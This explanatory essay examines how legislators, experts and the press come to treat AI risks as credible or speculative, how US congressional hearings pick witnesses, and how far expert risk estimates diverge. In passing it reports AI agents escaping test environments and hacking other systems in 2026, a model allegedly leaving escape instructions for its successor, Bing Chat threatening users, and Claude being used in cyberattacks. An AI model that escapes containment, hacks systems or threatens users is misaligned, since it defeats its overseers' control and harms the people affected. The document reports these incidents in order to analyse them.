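# Credible and speculative AI risks in public debate, and who testifies about them to legislators

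## What a legislative hearing is and which AI risks are in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of lawmaking in the United States and Britain after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Few legislators have technical training, so they learn what the technology does and might do from their staff, lobbyists, government agencies, reporters, and the witnesses whom committees invite to testify in public. In these discussions, speakers treat some dangers of AI as established and others as speculation. A danger that legislators regard as speculation may never get a hearing, let alone a law. People also use the word "speculation" loosely, and it can mean either that a harm has not happened yet or that the evidence for it is weak.

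### Eight families of risk

Discrimination is one of the longest-documented AI risks. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters because face recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to video of a shoplifter. Civil rights groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, have campaigned hardest on this risk, together with academics who measure how error rates differ by race and sex. They make similar complaints about software that screens job applicants and tenants.

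The next risk is fraud, much of which now involves deepfakes, which are AI-made audio or video of real people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants, including the company's finance chief, were deepfakes. Banks, consumer agencies and election officials warn about deception. Performers object to the use of their voices and faces without permission, and so do women whose likenesses strangers have put into pornography.

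Parents alerted legislators to the harm chatbots can do to children, with support from pediatricians, psychologists and state attorneys general. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on the companion service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company.

Job loss is harder to attribute to AI in any one case. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and a year later it was hiring people for that work again. Unions have raised the issue most steadily, and some heads of AI companies have raised it too. Data centers, by contrast, burden particular places. Residents of southwest Memphis objected when Elon Musk's company xAI powered a new data center with dozens of gas turbines near their homes. Neighbors, environmental lawyers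 and advocates for electricity customers usually lead the opposition.

The remaining families of risk concern security. In September 2025 hackers used Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic, to attack about thirty organizations and got into a few of them. Anthropic identified the hackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group. Security agencies, security firms and AI developers warn about such cyberattacks. Many of the same people, along with biosecurity specialists, warn about biological misuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI models might supply the steps unskilled people lack to carry out a large biological attack.

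Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell discussed the possibility at the same hearing as Amodei, and AI safety nonprofits have campaigned on it, some warning of human extinction. Until the summer of 2026, opponents could answer that nothing of the sort had happened outside an experiment. It then emerged that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. House Democrats sent the companies written questions that August, including one asking OpenAI whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*).

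In this debate, "present harms" usually means harms that have already occurred and can be documented. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm, such as mass casualties from an AI-aided attack. An existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or an equally permanent loss. Some of the eight families of risk fit more than one category. Cyberattacks, for example, are a daily nuisance and could cause a disaster. The campaigners are hard to sort into camps too, since the executives who warn about biological weapons and unemployment also sell the AI systems in question.

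### How a hearing in Congress comes about

A hearing is a formal session in which a committee questions invited witnesses and publishes a record. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, sorts hearings into four types in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026). Legislative hearings gather information for a bill or a possible bill, oversight hearings review the work of government agencies, investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing, and Senate committees hold confirmation hearings on the president's nominees. A committee can hold a legislative hearing without a bill and does not have to write one afterwards.

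The committee's chair, a member of the chamber's majority party, chooses a hearing's topic and date. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), in the edition on scheduling, lists the usual considerations: an issue's national prominence, the president's proposals, the interests of particular members, and the concerns of constituents and interest groups. House chairs must ordinarily give a week's public notice of the date, place and subject. An AI danger that has not yet affected any constituents most often gets a hearing because a member has taken it up personally.

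Staff then look for witnesses and often interview them beforehand, and the chair sends each one a letter of invitation. Nobody can testify to Congress uninvited. The majority chooses most of the witnesses, and the minority's share depends on the committee. House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) described some committees that gave the minority a third of the witnesses and others that gave it one on each panel. If a minority with only one witness wants to hear both a researcher worried about loss of control and a lawyer for people rejected by hiring software, it must choose between them, unless the majority happens to invite the other.

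Under the House's "minority witness rule", which goes back to a 1970 reform act, a majority of a committee's minority members can demand at least one day of hearings with their own witnesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), members rarely invoke the rule because the two sides generally negotiate the witness list. The chair still controls the extra day's date and logistics, and need not allow testimony outside the announced subject. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations, and senators seldom use it either.

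A panel of witnesses is not necessarily a fair sample of expert opinion. *Hearings on the Hill*, a study of tens of thousands of hearings by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, treats the witness list as the product of a selective search for both useful facts and support. They found that committees hear more analysis when a hearing is exploratory. When a hearing concerns a particular bill, the chair has a position to defend and picks witnesses who will help pass the bill.

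Witnesses file written testimony before the hearing. Senate rules call for it at least a day ahead, and many House committees set their own deadlines. In the House, witnesses from outside government must also attach a résumé and disclosures, which the Congressional Research Service lists in *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). They must disclose any federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also disclose whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organization with an interest in the matter. The rule does not cover private funding, so a witness whose institute depends on donations from an AI company, or from a philanthropist who fears human extinction, need not report them under it.

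The chair opens the hearing with a statement, the witnesses summarize their written testimony, and members take turns asking questions. House members get five minutes each, and the turns usually alternate between the parties. Five minutes suits a question about a lawsuit or a child's death better than one about how a developer tests a model for dangerous behavior, and a member can spend the whole turn on a speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that committees may arrange the lineup so that a celebrity attracts coverage or one witness can answer another. Most House committees have rarely put witnesses under oath outside investigations.

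After a hearing, the committee usually publishes a transcript, often with written answers to follow-up questions and letters from people who did not appear. According to *Congressional Hearings*, a page on the government's GovInfo archive, this takes between two months and two years for most hearings, and some committees' records never reach the archive. Written statements and video come out much sooner, so reporters and advocates work from those.

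### Who can compel a witness

Most people accept an invitation to testify. When someone refuses, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026), most House committees let the chair authorize a subpoena alone, while Senate chairs usually need either a committee vote or the agreement of the ranking member, who leads the minority on the committee. Many House committees do require the chair to consult or notify the ranking member. Senators in the minority can often obstruct a subpoena, but the minority cannot authorize one by itself in either chamber. Its members can move that the committee issue one, and several such motions passed on the House Oversight Committee in 2025 and 2026, in an investigation unrelated to AI, when a few members of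 the majority voted with the minority.

This is why House Democrats, who were in the minority, could only request that the heads of the largest AI companies testify under oath about the incidents of summer 2026. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to ask for public hearings. Press accounts treated the decision as Johnson's, but committee chairs formally schedule hearings, though the Speaker's wishes carry weight with them. The parallel letters to the companies were also requests, and the signatories had no power to enforce the deadline.

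*Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) lists other tools a minority can still use, including requests to the Government Accountability Office (the auditor that works for Congress), its own reports, and unofficial public events. In April 2025, Democrats held one such event, a "shadow hearing" with former Justice Department lawyers and no Republicans (Wright, 2025, *Democrats hold 'shadow hearing' on what they call Trump's attacks*). These events can attract press coverage, but the minority cannot compel anyone to attend.

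### What is not a hearing

A markup is the meeting at which committee members propose amendments to a bill, vote on them, and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber. No panel of witnesses testifies. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (2025) that a committee can mark up a bill without first holding a hearing on it, so an AI bill can advance without public testimony.

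Roundtables are easier to confuse with hearings because members sit in their usual places and question invited guests, sometimes on camera. House Oversight Democrats, in *Republicans' Loss of Operational Control of the Oversight Committee* (2026), complained that the committee's Republicans had begun to hold roundtables instead of hearings, including one on AI and American power on April 16, 2026. They pointed out that guests at a roundtable take no oath, the minority has no right to invite its own guests, and nobody can move for a subpoena. The memo is partisan, but Glenn Grothman, the Republican who chaired a roundtable that March, gave a compatible explanation. He said he wanted to stop members of both parties from interrupting with motions on unrelated topics.

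Private briefings leave even less of a public record. Company staff, officials or researchers meet legislators or their aides, no rule requires anyone to present the other side, and the public may never learn that the meeting took place. By contrast, anyone can answer a call for written comments. Federal agencies invite comments on most proposed regulations, and the White House received more than 10,000 replies when it asked for views on its AI plan in early 2025. UK parliamentary committees typically begin an inquiry with such a call, then choose some people to question in person. Many US state legislatures and the New York City Council also let members of the public sign up to speak at hearings, but Congress does not.

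### Framing and agenda setting

Framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some causes, victims and remedies over others. The same facts of Robert Williams's arrest can be framed in at least three ways. If the problem was inaccurate software, the remedy is better testing. If the problem was that police trusted a computer match and skipped the detective work, the remedy is a rule against arrests based on a match alone, which Detroit accepted in a 2024 settlement. If the problem was that police could search millions of license photos at all, the remedy may be a ban. Framing need not be dishonest, and nobody can describe a case without it, but whoever supplies the frame that legislators adopt influences which law they pass.

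Agenda setting is influence over which issues get attention, not over what people decide about them. News editors, presidents and campaigners have this influence. In Congress, committee chairs hold most of it. Their staff and party leaders pick out the small share of bills that a committee will take seriously, and scheduling a hearing signals that a subject deserves the committee's time. Events can also put a subject on the agenda. Ban and colleagues counted two hearings where someone mentioned "coronavirus" in 2019, thirty-nine in February 2020, and more than fifty in the first two weeks of that March. A danger with no such event behind it depends much more on persuasion, which puts warnings about AI's future harms at a disadvantage whether or not they are correct.

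The remaining questions are how legislators, journalists and the public come to regard some AI risks as credible and others as speculative, and whom legislators hear before they decide. The answers affect each other. A committee chair who thinks loss of control is science fiction will not invite a witness to talk about it, and voters who never see such a witness have one less reason to think the chair is wrong.

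## What it means to call a risk credible or speculative

In April 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper El País that the idea of AI systems escaping control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her beside other skeptics whose objections sound similar. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, doubted speculative and somewhat futuristic predictions of what AI would be able to do. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru asked why anyone should believe people who invest heavily in AI and switch from praising it to warning about it. Mitchell questioned how likely the outcome was, Clegg questioned forecasts of the technology, and Gebru questioned the people giving the warnings.

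Someone who calls a risk speculative may mean that the harm has not happened yet, that there is no agreement on how probable it is, that its mechanism is untested, that it lies far in the future, or that the person warning about it is ignorant or has something to gain. Speakers often mean several of these at once. Each can be true without the others, so evidence that answers one objection may not answer the rest.

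### Five meanings of the word

One strict test counts a risk as credible only if the harm has already happened to someone and a record of it exists. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit meets this test. If engineers agree that a cracked dam will give way in the next heavy rain, their warning fails it, though the warning is speculative only in that the harm has not happened yet. A legislature that used no other test would never act on a warning about a first occurrence.

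The odds of nuclear war are disputed, though little else about it is. Atomic bombs have killed people, physicists know how they work, and an exchange could start this year, yet estimates of the yearly chance differ widely. In this section, a risk is credible if competent people looking at the same evidence arrive at roughly the same probability, even a low one. If everyone agreed that a danger had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be improbable but not speculative, so Mitchell's two adjectives are separate objections.

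In the 1950s epidemiologists could measure how much more often smokers got lung cancer before anyone could show in detail the mechanism by which smoke produced tumors. A risk is credible in its mechanism when someone has demonstrated the steps from cause to harm, in a laboratory or in real use. Demonstrations are often partial. For example, a test in which an AI model correctly explains one stage of making a pathogen provides little evidence about whether a novice could complete the others.

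An asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and astronomers understand the physics of such impacts and roughly agree on how often they happen. The next one is probably tens of millions of years away. Distance in time makes a risk less credible only relative to how long a remedy takes, because a danger twenty years away is urgent if the defense against it takes twenty-five.

Burglary is a common crime with a familiar mechanism, and insurers know the odds. A customer may still discount a locksmith's warning about it because the locksmith sells locks. A credible speaker knows the subject and has no strong reason to distort the truth, or has at least disclosed any such reason.

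### The claim and the person making it

A claim about a risk is as credible as the evidence for it, whoever makes it. A speaker's credibility is a reason to believe claims the listener cannot check. Legislators can check very little during a hearing, so they rely on the speaker's credibility, and attacks on a claim easily turn into attacks on the person who made it.

Motives alone are a poor guide to whether a risk is credible. A company that warns about its own product may be admitting something against its interest, advertising the product's power, or inviting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Only independent evidence about the danger can show whether the company is right.

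Each side can accuse the other of ignorance. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Some 63% knew nothing about, or knew only the name of, a basic concept in AI safety called "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. The safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning methods. A Nobel laureate or a successful engineer can therefore be an expert on AI and still be new to the particular danger under discussion.

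### How far the experts' odds differ

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace. One question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%. An advocate can accurately quote either the median or the mean, but neither shows how widely the answers varied.

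Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models, and the middle 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models probably reflect published polls and their makers' training choices, so he does not treat the answers as independent judgments. An aide who asks a chatbot for the odds will get a single number, about 10%, that doesn't show how much researchers disagree.

Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard put the same risk at about 50% before the discussion began. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are not a representative sample, and the organizers had also changed the wording slightly. The researcher surveys have milder forms of this problem. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic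 Risks*, Mitchell said she had ignored her own invitation and guessed that people keen to have their voices heard were more likely to reply. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

Forecasting researchers have tried to do better by recruiting panels and asking them precise questions. In 2022 they ran a tournament with specialists in various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from any cause of 6% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. A successor project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), began with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere and surveys them every month.

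The panel's most relevant results, from May and June 2026, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

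*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), published the same summer, reported far higher numbers. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Assuming no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. AI systems with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. False information, which most people would class as a present harm, got 12.8%.

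The two studies disagree less than they appear to, partly because they define catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. The forecasting panel required about 800 million deaths. A legislator who hears that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe learns very little without the definition. The Delphi figures may also be too high because experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, and people who do that tend to give every level some probability. This may be one reason none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even when the experts assumed sensible precautions. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

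Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Williams's estimate assumes that governments do nothing, so it would not be refuted if governments acted and people survived.

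Researchers may also think a risk is real without worrying about it most. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a 2024 University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, since a person can give that estimate and still worry more about disinformation.

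### Why they differ

Some disagreement remains even when people use the same definitions, deadlines and conditions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied it on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, paired optimists with pessimists, and identified where they contradicted each other. On existential risk, about 40% of the underlying contradictions concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. Statements of present fact made up 39% of the premises.

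Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the danger of extinction from AI near zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it at 99%. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what current systems can do. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, and thinks well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and says an existential failure allows no second attempt. Better information about present-day AI would not settle their disagreement quickly. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and they may leave their values unstated, though Koçak and colleagues tried to infer unstated premises.

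Field found a similar split in the survey of 111 experts. One cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Among people who knew of scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests unfamiliarity may explain some of the skepticism. But the causation could run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about overseeing it. Only about a tenth of those invited took part.

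Experts also disagree about dates. In April and May 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) thought it 80% likely that AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. Someone who accepts the early end of that range may think loss of control could happen within a few election cycles, while someone who accepts the late end would place it decades away.

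### A committee that graded risks by date

*Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024 by the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, rates AI risks on the scale used in the government's National Risk Register. The scale runs from "minor" (one to eight deaths) to "catastrophic" (more than a thousand deaths or tens of billions of pounds in losses). The committee expected AI-assisted cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation to do minor to moderate damage over the next three years. It judged catastrophic harm unlikely in that period but would not rule it out. It considered existential harm almost certain not to occur within three years and highly likely not to occur within ten.

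The committee noted that some organizations might have an interest in emphasizing or downplaying risk. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told members that there were no agreed warning signs for the catastrophic cases. The committee's chair publicly warned against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", according to Whittaker's *Large language models and generative AI*, written for a law firm. Her phrase combines two objections, that the risks are distant in time and that they are unlikely.

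The three years end in February 2027. No known AI incident has killed a thousand people, so the grades have held, but much of the reasoning behind them is out of date. The committee had evidence that AI agents able to roam the internet and carry out sophisticated hacks did not yet exist. That was before the Claude-aided attack of September 2025 and the agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. Stuart Russell had told the committee that language models could not make and execute long-term plans. By May 2026 the research group METR had found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate.

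The September 2025 attack fits the committee's expectation that AI would at first make familiar crimes easier, but agents that break out on their own do not. The ten-year grade for existential harm is still within the range of expert opinion, since the 2026 panel's median estimate, assuming rapid progress, was a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030.

### Four hard cases

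Some of the five objections apply to the warning Dario Amodei gave a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on July 25, 2023, and others do not. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) groups AI's dangers by when they might arise. Short-term risks, such as bias, privacy violations and misinformation, were already present or soon would be. Medium-term risks were two to three years off, and long-term ones included a possible threat to humanity as a whole, which he admitted might sound like science fiction. He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, and above all on biological weapons. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), he told them that this period posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

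His evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity specialists on whether AI models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 supplied some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from the pace of improvement, he forecast that models might soon supply the rest if nobody put safeguards in place. The harm had not happened and there was no agreed estimate of the risk, but part of the mechanism had been tested and the forecast date was close.

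The senators had to take the study largely on trust, since Amodei described it only in outline and offered private briefings. That was reasonable, because the details might help an attacker, but it meant that their trust depended much on his own standing, and he ran a company that both understood the models and sold them. Some of the coverage then blurred his categories. The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) added that the risk "could cause human extinction", although Amodei had placed bioweapons in the medium term and the threat to humanity in the long term.

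The period his forecast covered ended in July 2026. He had forecast a capability, not an attack, so the absence of an attack does not refute him. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training with such weapons. That supports the forecast, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from the same company as the forecast.

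Discrimination is almost the reverse. The harm has happened, the mechanism is familiar, and anyone can inspect the court record of a wrongful arrest or remeasure a program's error rates, but how common the harm is remains in dispute. One arrest proves that face recognition can lead police to the wrong man, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many searches police ran and how many of the resulting arrests were mistaken. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face told the Lords committee that complex social issues were "frankly impossible" to quantify or robustly evaluate. The committee called language models particularly prone to bias, but its scale counted deaths, injuries and money, not bias, so even the best-established harm on the list can look small.

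Some claims about AI and job loss describe what has already happened, and others are forecasts. Amodei said in his testimony that job loss fitted none of his three periods neatly. Klarna's reversal shows how hard it is to interpret a company's announcement that AI has replaced staff. The Lords committee thought some disruption was likely but "imminent and widespread" unemployment was implausible. When Koçak and colleagues analyzed arguments about employment, they found that nearly half of the underlying contradictions were about forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the economy would absorb the displaced workers without help, as optimists say it did after earlier waves of automation, and about how much government owes the people who lose out. When a union and an AI executive both warn about job losses, the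 union may mean layoffs this year while the executive means a future economy.

That day Amodei also wrote that in the next few years AI could greatly accelerate treatments for diseases such as cancer, lower the cost of energy and revolutionize education. He offered this promise as one reason for building the technology despite its dangers. Like his warning, it had not come true, had no agreed odds, and rested on the same extrapolation over roughly the same period. His commercial interest in it was, if anything, plainer. Yet legislators seldom call such promises speculative. The Lords committee graded dangers by date and likelihood, but gave neither when it concluded that language models had "significant potential" to benefit the economy and society.

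One reason people ask for more proof of AI's risks than of its promised benefits may be that a warning usually comes with a request for a law, and people expect proof from whoever wants a change. That is a position on how much evidence a law needs, and it does not make the promises better supported. People also use promises to argue about laws, as when someone opposes a restriction by saying it would delay a cure.

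In the table, "yes" means that the case is speculative in that sense. The bioweapons and cancer rows describe the claims as they stood in July 2023, and both rows have the same entries.

| Case | Has not happened | Odds in dispute | Mechanism untested | Far off | Speaker open to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided bioweapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Discrimination | No | Yes | No | No | No |
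| Job loss | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Faster cancer treatments | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

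## How much evidence a law should wait for

People who want a danger proved before legislators regulate it usually call their position evidence-based policy. The phrase became common in arguments about AI in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. Before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from such models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects this and other calls to wait and answers them. Both sides accept the need for evidence but disagree about how much of it a law needs, what kind counts, and what legislators should do in the meantime.

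### The argument for waiting

Companies have to pay lawyers and engineers to comply with rules, and a large company can afford this more easily than a start-up. A rule that delays a useful product also hurts the people it would have helped, even though they will never know it.

Rules written early are often wrong, because legislators must guess how a changing technology will develop. Some governments, for example, regulate AI models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers a question. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, that the training thresholds may therefore work less well.

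Insurers price fire cover using records of past fires, but no such records exist for AI systems that escape human control. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called probability estimates for such risks meaningless, because there are no past data to check them against.

Those who accept these premises conclude that legislators should act on demonstrated harm and otherwise rely on existing laws. The best-known version comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) would keep the existing rules until people understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* takes the same position. Agencies should enforce criminal, civil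 rights and consumer law against people who misuse AI, and any new law should address a defined marginal risk. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado told an audience in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), adding that people like him should have a voice in the debate but not drive it.

The argument also assumes that waiting does little harm and that evidence will emerge in the meantime, though its supporters seldom state either premise. Both are plausible when each harm is small and the victims know who caused it. They are less plausible for hiring software, since rejected applicants rarely learn that a program made the decision. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford center on geopolitics, dismissed rules against AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem". The demand for proof can therefore block laws against present harms as well as speculative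 ones.

### Why the evidence may not turn up

Casper and his coauthors reply that a high standard of proof leads legislators to systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is a skewed sample. One reason is that companies disclose what suits them. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could learn little from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler bias in how it describes people survives the training and is harder to detect.

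A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke apart during its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes were one reason people discounted the warnings about that launch.

The researchers are not a neutral group, since many work for AI companies or have taken their money. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they stressed technical performance far more than users' rights or ethics. Casper and colleagues point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, did not disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies.

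This shows that a lack of evidence means little when nobody has looked, or when those who looked had reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't establish how large the neglected risks are. Researchers who worry about AI also choose what to study, so their sample may be skewed too.

The proposed remedy depends on the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a nutrition-label requirement does for a food company. Casper and his coauthors accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing information.

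They list fifteen such measures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced models, document each model's size and intended uses, assess its risks, and let independent experts do the same. Developers would also publish plans for reducing the risks, monitor the model after release, and describe their security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. Regulators would see the full documents, and the public would see an edited version. Courts could compare a company's documents with its competitors'. AI-made content would carry labels. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

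On this view, the law must require companies to document dangers because they otherwise have a reason not to. Legal advisers warn engineers that an email about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit. If every developer must record its risks, and a court can compare the records, having a sparse record counts against a developer.

In February 2025 the European Union had nine of the fifteen measures in full and five in part, while Britain and the United States each had only a government institute. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that China, the EU and the United States had begun introducing safety evaluations, disclosures, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. New York and Illinois have also passed similar laws, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

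Casper and his coauthors respond to the complaint about burdens by saying that leading developers have already promised to do the most expensive things on the list. That is a good answer for OpenAI or Google, but not for a smaller company that promised nothing. They respond to the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators that stricter laws were necessary. But the line between the two kinds of regulation is less clear than they suggest, because a duty to complete an outside assessment before release can delay a product as long as a temporary ban.

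### Tobacco and fossil fuels

The comparison with tobacco is about what companies did with evidence they already had. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how cigarette makers responded to the lung cancer studies of the 1950s. They stressed uncertainty in public and funded research organizations that would call for more studies, although their own research confirmed the danger. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and from 1966 cigarette packs carried a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The industry had lobbied for that single line and against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Full disclosure came largely through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies at least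 $200 billion over the next 25 years.

In 1965 a cancer doctor testified to Congress that government should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues quote him without attribution alongside passages from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047 and a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change. They ask readers to guess who said what. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay. He later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

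In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. Bommasani and colleagues write that ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

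By 1965 the evidence against cigarettes was strong, so demanding proof was a way of ignoring it. Climate change is closer to the disputed AI risks, because the forecast came before most of the damage and policymakers had to decide whether to trust a model. Neither case shows that a person who asks for more evidence today is wrong or insincere. Similar wording is weak evidence of insincerity, because honest and paid skeptics would use much the same words.

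AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in what they admit. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that the companies building the most powerful systems "admit their products pose catastrophic risks" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Cigarette makers denied the risks of their products for decades. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil industries. But all three industries have private knowledge. In a 2024 index, major AI developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models after release.

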